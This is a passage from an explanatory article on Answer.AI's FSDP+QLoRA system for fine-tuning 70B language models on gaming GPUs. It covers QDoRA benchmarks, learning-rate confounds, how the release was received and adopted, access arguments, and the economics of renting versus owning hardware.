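QDoRA, the method that Turgutlu's post introduced, applies an existing variant of LoRA to a 4-bit model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. A column containing 3 and 4, for instance, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA trains the two separately. In the notation used earlier for LoRA, the new weights are

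W′ = m × (W + L₁L₂) / ‖W + L₁L₂‖

where the division scales every column to length 1 and m holds one trainable length per column. The lengths start at their original values, so training begins from the pretrained model, as in LoRA. To double a column without turning it, DoRA has only to change one number in m, whereas LoRA has to find adapters whose product equals that column. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, m adds 8,192 numbers to the 262,000 in a pair of rank-16 adapters. QDoRA keeps W frozen in 4 bits and trains m and the adapters.

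Liu and colleagues argue that this makes DoRA behave more like full fine-tuning. In their measurements, full fine-tuning tended to change a column's length or its direction but not both, with a correlation of −0.62 between the two changes. The correlation was −0.31 for DoRA and +0.83 for LoRA. Llama 2 7B averaged 79.7 on eight commonsense tests with DoRA, compared with 77.6 with LoRA. However, the team adjusted DoRA's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, while the LoRA baseline used settings from an earlier paper.

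In an introduction to Turgutlu's post, Howard wrote that QDoRA was as accurate as full training for continued pretraining. Nvidia, whose researchers developed DoRA, promoted the result as QDoRA beating QLoRA and slightly outperforming full fine-tuning. The scores strongly support only the lead over QLoRA. With 100,000 samples, QDoRA solved 156 of the 500 problems and full fine-tuning solved 130, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that gap is about 5.6 points, so the difference could be chance. QLoRA solved 59 problems, 14.2 points behind full fine-tuning, with a margin of 4.8. A problem-by-problem comparison might narrow these margins, but Turgutlu gives only totals. The margins also leave out variation between training runs, because each method has only one score.

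QDoRA has a clearer advantage for anyone who wants to run the finished model in 4 bits. Quantizing the fully fine-tuned model afterwards cut its score from 0.26 to 0.168, compared with 0.312 for QDoRA. At the time, though, an unmerged QDoRA model was slow. On one A5000 it answered 15 requests a minute, compared with 104 after the team merged the adapters into 16-bit weights, but merging this way gives up the memory saving.

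### The learning rate problem

QLoRA's poor score on Orca-Math may be due more to the test's settings than to the method. Turgutlu used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method and did no tuning. According to the post, tuning might put full fine-tuning ahead, but the untuned rate probably hurt QLoRA more.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested a range of learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same ratio on a 4-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA. For full fine-tuning, Dettmers and colleagues searched a range that includes 0.00001. Answer.AI's README uses 0.0002 in a QLoRA example, and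 Schmid's 70B run used the same rate.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) show how much the learning rate can affect scores. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics with LoRA and several variants, including DoRA. At a rate of about 0.00001, with 64 samples per step, LoRA scored 6.9% and DoRA 6.7%. At their best rates, which were more than 50 times higher, they scored 20.5% and 20.8%. On Llama 2 7B, the model in Turgutlu's test, the best mathematics scores of LoRA and four variants differed by at most 0.43 points. Lee and colleagues also checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate.

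A low learning rate can explain why QLoRA did badly on Orca-Math, but not why QDoRA did well at the same rate. Lee and colleagues found no advantage for DoRA over LoRA at low learning rates in their experiments. Answer.AI's different result could be due to the model, the scaling of the adapters or its code for the two methods.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when the learning rate was tuned for each method and the adapters covered all the main layers. LoRA also used about two-thirds as much computation, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. It fell behind when the data held more information than the adapters could store, and in some tests with very large batches. Limited adapter capacity is unlikely to explain the Orca-Math result. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can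 store 2 bits per parameter, and it puts typical training text at about 1 bit per token. By those figures, Turgutlu's adapters, with about 2% as many parameters as the 7B model, could hold about 280 million bits, while 100,000 samples at the maximum length would contain about 205 million.

On a home machine, training time would limit fine-tuning long before adapter capacity did. By the same rough estimate, adapters with 1% as many parameters as a 70B model could hold the information in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the speeds the team measured, training on that much text would take 34 days on two 4090s and 91 days on two 3090s.

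But finding a good learning rate takes several runs, and each one is slow at home. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The learning rates were fixed in advance, with LoRA's set at the usual ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points. Both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score on the validation data by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, LoRA worked well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did.

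Two fine-tuning methods can also score equally on a new task but differ in how much of its older abilities the model loses. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that models trained with LoRA forget less overall, but that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of what the model had forgotten, with little loss on the new task. The paper predicts that they will build up, and forgetting will worsen, when a user fine-tunes the same model several times in a row.

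## Reception, adoption and the claim to open up model training

Howard posted the project on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the username jph00. His title, *Fine tune a 70B language model at home*, was more exact than the announcement's. He wrote that open-source model builders had asked him for multi-GPU QLoRA training more than anything else. One snapshot of the thread shows 589 points and 145 comments.

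Other coverage kept the announcement's broader word, "training". The Decoder, an AI news site, headed its article *New method enables industry-scale LLM training on gaming GPUs* and never mentioned fine-tuning. The newsletter AI News also described a tool for "training" 70B models on consumer cards. Two days after the release, Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read weblog, clarified that the work was about fine-tuning an existing model, "not necessarily training one from scratch". This understated the limit, because QLoRA cannot train a model from scratch. At least one user was also unsure what the system could do. Ecosyste.ms' *AnswerDotAI/fsdp_qlora issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's public issue list from autumn 2024, includes the question "Can i use this script to pre-train models?"

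Fine-tuning a model takes far less computation than pretraining one. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. At the 477 tokens a second that Answer.AI measured on two RTX 4090s, one pass through that text would take about 130 years. On two RTX 3090s it would take about 360. Actual pretraining would be slower still, and it needs 840GB of memory, more than the cards have. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 samples, which the 4090s can finish in 12 hours, covers about 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of Llama 2's pretraining text.

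Two gaming cards cannot pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model, but Howard does not regard this as much of a loss. He told Latent Space that starting from random weights makes sense only if nobody has ever trained a model on similar data. He wanted researchers to treat pretraining and fine-tuning as a continuum, and to expect much larger changes from further training of an existing model. Individuals can still pretrain some models. Howard mentioned that Turgutlu had once built a Turkish language model from scratch, alone, in his spare time and with no budget.

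The announcement also included an endorsement from Teknium, the creator of the OpenHermes models and datasets, which had more than half a million downloads. Teknium said that "gigantic, hundreds of billions of parameter models are now accessible by small labs". Answer.AI had shown nothing of that size; the largest model in its benchmarks had 70 billion parameters, and main memory was already a problem with that model.

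### Adoption by other software

At release, the system was hard to use outside Answer.AI's own script. According to the README, the usual loading function in Hugging Face's Transformers library could not load a model into the new storage format, so users had to write their own loading code or copy Answer.AI's. Hugging Face soon fixed this. *Fully Sharded Data Parallel*, a guide in the documentation for Hugging Face's PEFT library, credits Answer.AI for the method and lists the versions of five libraries that work together. With those versions installed, a user sets the storage type to match the rest of the model and starts an ordinary training run.

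The guide also reports memory measurements that Answer.AI's benchmarks lack. Hugging Face fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on samples of up to 2,048 tokens, with two samples per card. With CPU offloading, the run used 19.6GB on each card and about 107GB of main memory. Without offloading, it used 35.6GB on each card, far more than a gaming card has. In this set-up, two 24GB cards could therefore fine-tune the model only by also using the computer's main memory. Despite these figures, the guide's caveats describe the memory saving from offloading as untested. They also warn that merging the adapters into the model would fail with an error.

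Axolotl, another fine-tuning tool, added initially experimental support for the method within days. Axolotl's *FSDP + QLoRA* now describes the combination as essential for fine-tuning models of 70 billion parameters or more on consumer cards. The tool supports it for Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models. With FSDP2, Axolotl can also let offloaded weights overflow from main memory onto disk, though this is slower. On GitHub, a user asked the developers of another tool, H2O LLM Studio, to add the method, partly to allow training of larger models on older data-centre cards such as Nvidia's V100.

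In July 2026, the documentation for bitsandbytes 0.50.0 still credited Answer.AI with the technique, and its sample code still loaded Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. The documentation shows that the developers have kept the feature, but not how many people use it.

Finished models would be better evidence, but few are named. In *You can now train a 70b language model at home*, Answer.AI wrote that it had trained "a variety of practically useful models" with the script, but it didn't name any. According to a later update to the post, Axolotl's version had been used to train "Mixtral and other models". Marie's Llama 3.1 70B run on two rented RTX 3090s and Schmid's Llama 3 70B run on four 24GB cards show that people outside the project could use the method, but both were demonstrations for readers.

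Interest in the repository surged after its release and then faded. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, recorded 831 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 124 forks (copies of the repository) on 12 March 2024, six days after the release. Around the start of 2026, SourcePulse's *fsdp_qlora by AnswerDotAI* showed 1,528 stars, five of them added in the past month. The code had not changed for ten months, and nobody had opened an issue or proposed a change in 30 days. Unsloth, the tool whose developer had pointed Answer.AI to HQQ, had 46,000 stars on the same site.

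These numbers are compatible with either success or failure. Warner and colleagues wrote *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* partly to help developers add the method to their own libraries, and once Hugging Face and Axolotl had done so, most people had no reason to visit the original script. Stars show how many people noticed a project, and nobody publishes a count of FSDP and QLoRA runs. There is some evidence that QLoRA itself remains in commercial use. In a March 2026 Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 Fine-Tuning Guide*, a commenter said the delivery company DoorDash used QLoRA for a model that extracts product attributes. But QLoRA also runs on a single card, so this is weak evidence that Answer.AI's contribution is in use.

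### Answer.AI's case for wider access

Answer.AI argued in its announcement that gaming cards perform similarly to data-centre cards costing more than ten times as much, and that only the gaming cards' smaller memory keeps them from training large models. A desktop with two RTX 4090s cost under $10,000 in 2024, and building one from second-hand parts could cost less than half as much as buying one pre-built.

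The team's own benchmarks support a weaker claim than "similar performance". On the 70B job, four H100s were 6.6 times as fast as two 4090s, so each H100 was about 3.3 times as fast as a 4090. Part of the gap arose because the 4090s had too little memory and had to use offloading. But the H100 machine cost around $150,000, at least 15 times as much as the desktop, so the desktop did more than twice as much work per dollar of purchase price.

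In the announcement, Answer.AI said it wanted everyone to be able to adapt a model to their own needs and so be "in control of their own AI systems", because using models that others have built "is not enough". Howard told Latent Space that his colleagues worried about centralization and believed that too many organizations were building "vanity foundation models" when they could have made better use of fine-tuning.

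Another argument is that nobody had done the work already because most organizations had little incentive to. Universities reward novelty, and joining two existing tools rarely leads to a prominent publication. The work also requires knowledge of more subjects than most academics are encouraged to learn. Large technology companies already own expensive cards, and startups struggle to justify free software and public research to their investors. Answer.AI, a public benefit company whose staff choose their own projects, had none of these problems.

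This account fits the engineering record, which consists largely of tedious repairs to other people's libraries. It is less convincing as a general explanation of why others neglected such work. QLoRA came from a university and FSDP from Meta, whose example code Howard relied on, and engineers at Hugging Face helped combine the two. Answer.AI released its system less than a year after QLoRA was published, and someone else might have joined the two tools a few months later. Still, Howard said that model builders were already asking for the feature, and Answer.AI delivered it.

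### Access and "democratization"

Answer.AI's announcement refers to making AI "accessible" and does not use the word "democratizing". Hugging Face's mission is to "democratize good machine learning", which Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) quote in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*. They examined 506 papers from major AI conferences that use words related to democracy. In the 213 that wrote of democratizing something, the word mostly meant easier access or lower cost, and three-quarters of the 213 gave no goal for it. The researchers recommend that others in the field either write "access", as Answer.AI did, or engage with theories of democracy.

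In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the term: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its benefits, and wider control over its governance. They note that these goals sometimes conflict. Answer.AI's system mainly concerns development, and only the fine-tuning part of it. It did little to widen use, because people could already run 4-bit models at home.

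The system affects the sharing of benefits indirectly. Its code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use it commercially without paying Answer.AI, but the developer of the original model can set its own conditions for using the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model decides how that copy behaves, but has no say in what data the original developer used, which models it releases or on what terms.

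The most serious limit on the claim that people can build their own models is their dependence on companies such as Meta to publish weights. The installation instructions include logging in to Hugging Face for access to Llama 2. If Meta and its competitors stopped publishing weights, home users could keep fine-tuning the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated. Howard's reply that almost nobody should start from random weights explains why fine-tuning is usually the sensible choice, but users still depend on someone else to supply the first model.

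Howard has tried to protect that supply in his policy writing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and probably fail to make society safer. In April 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission rather than an official Answer.AI statement.

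Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards a developer trained into a model before release. Howard's policy writing offers a general answer to such concerns, which is to regulate what people do with models. In a passage that Willison quoted in April 2024, he proposed rules for high-risk applications such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but none for model development itself. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) similarly recommends that laws cover complete systems and not the models inside them. Such rules would hold a hospital or a bank responsible for the system it deploys, but would be harder to enforce against someone who misuses a modified model in private.

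### Skill, price and the option of renting

Even with free software and a free model, a home user needs time and some expertise. Answer.AI advised anyone uncomfortable with debugging to wait a few months. Users reported such difficulties on the project's issue list. The longest discussion, with 39 comments, was about a crash on two RTX 4090s, the hardware the announcement recommended, and it was still open about seven months later. Another user reported that training on two GPUs instantly switched off the desktop. Others found that training ran only on the processor, or asked how to load the model they had just trained.

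The follow-up code for QDoRA had similar problems. A fast.ai forum user who repeated Turgutlu's experiment on two GPUs had to change a setting to keep 32 samples per update, then go back to an older version of the repository to find the script for merging the adapters. BenjaminBossan reported in the issue list that the DoRA code ignored two settings, including alpha, which controls how strongly the adapters affect the model.

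Hugging Face's integration is the best answer to this objection because it replaced custom loading code with a few settings. Users still have to prepare data, choose a learning rate and judge the result, but those tasks are the same on any hardware.

The price of the machine is harder to justify. Answer.AI's upper estimate for a dual-4090 desktop is $10,000, which would rent two RTX 3090s continuously for almost two years at $0.60 an hour for the pair. The $5,000 price of a machine built from second-hand parts would cover nearly a year of the same rental. Owners would also have to pay for electricity.

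By 2026 a user could also avoid splitting the model by renting a single 80GB card, which can train a 4-bit 70B model without FSDP or offloading. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 vs A100 80GB*, reviewed in October 2026, lists an A100 at $1.09 an hour and a 48GB RTX A6000 at $0.35. It recommends the 4090 for fine-tuning models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a hobby budget and the 80GB A100 for models of 34 billion and up. Thunder Compute has an interest in that advice because it rents out A100s, but its prices are a strong reason to rent for a user who needs only a few runs.

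Owning the GPUs has advantages over renting that hourly prices don't reflect. Private training data can stay on site, no provider can withdraw the machine or change its terms, and someone who already owns two gaming cards can repeat a failed run at little cost. These are good reasons for a hospital with confidential records or an enthusiast who trains every week to use their own hardware, but they apply to far fewer people than the "everyone" in Answer.AI's announcement.

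### Larger and smaller models since 2024

Answer.AI chose a 70B model because "only the largest models produce the best results", as it wrote in the announcement. Larger open-weight models soon followed. Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion that December. At 4 bits per weight, these models take up about 203GB and 336GB. Two 24GB cards could hold at most 96 billion 4-bit weights, even with nothing else in memory.

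Offloading shifts the limit from GPU memory to main memory. If main memory use grew in proportion to Hugging Face's figure of 107GB for a 70B model, the 405B model would need more than 600GB. A small lab with a large server might manage that, as Teknium predicted, but an ordinary desktop could not.

Smaller models often need only one card. Marie wrote in August 2024 that fine-tuning models of up to 35 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU was already relatively easy and cheap. In November 2026 Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. The model's 4-bit weights take about 13.5GB, leaving about 10GB of a 24GB card for training. Two such cards are most useful for models with about 35 billion to a little over 70 billion parameters, or for speeding up work on smaller ones.
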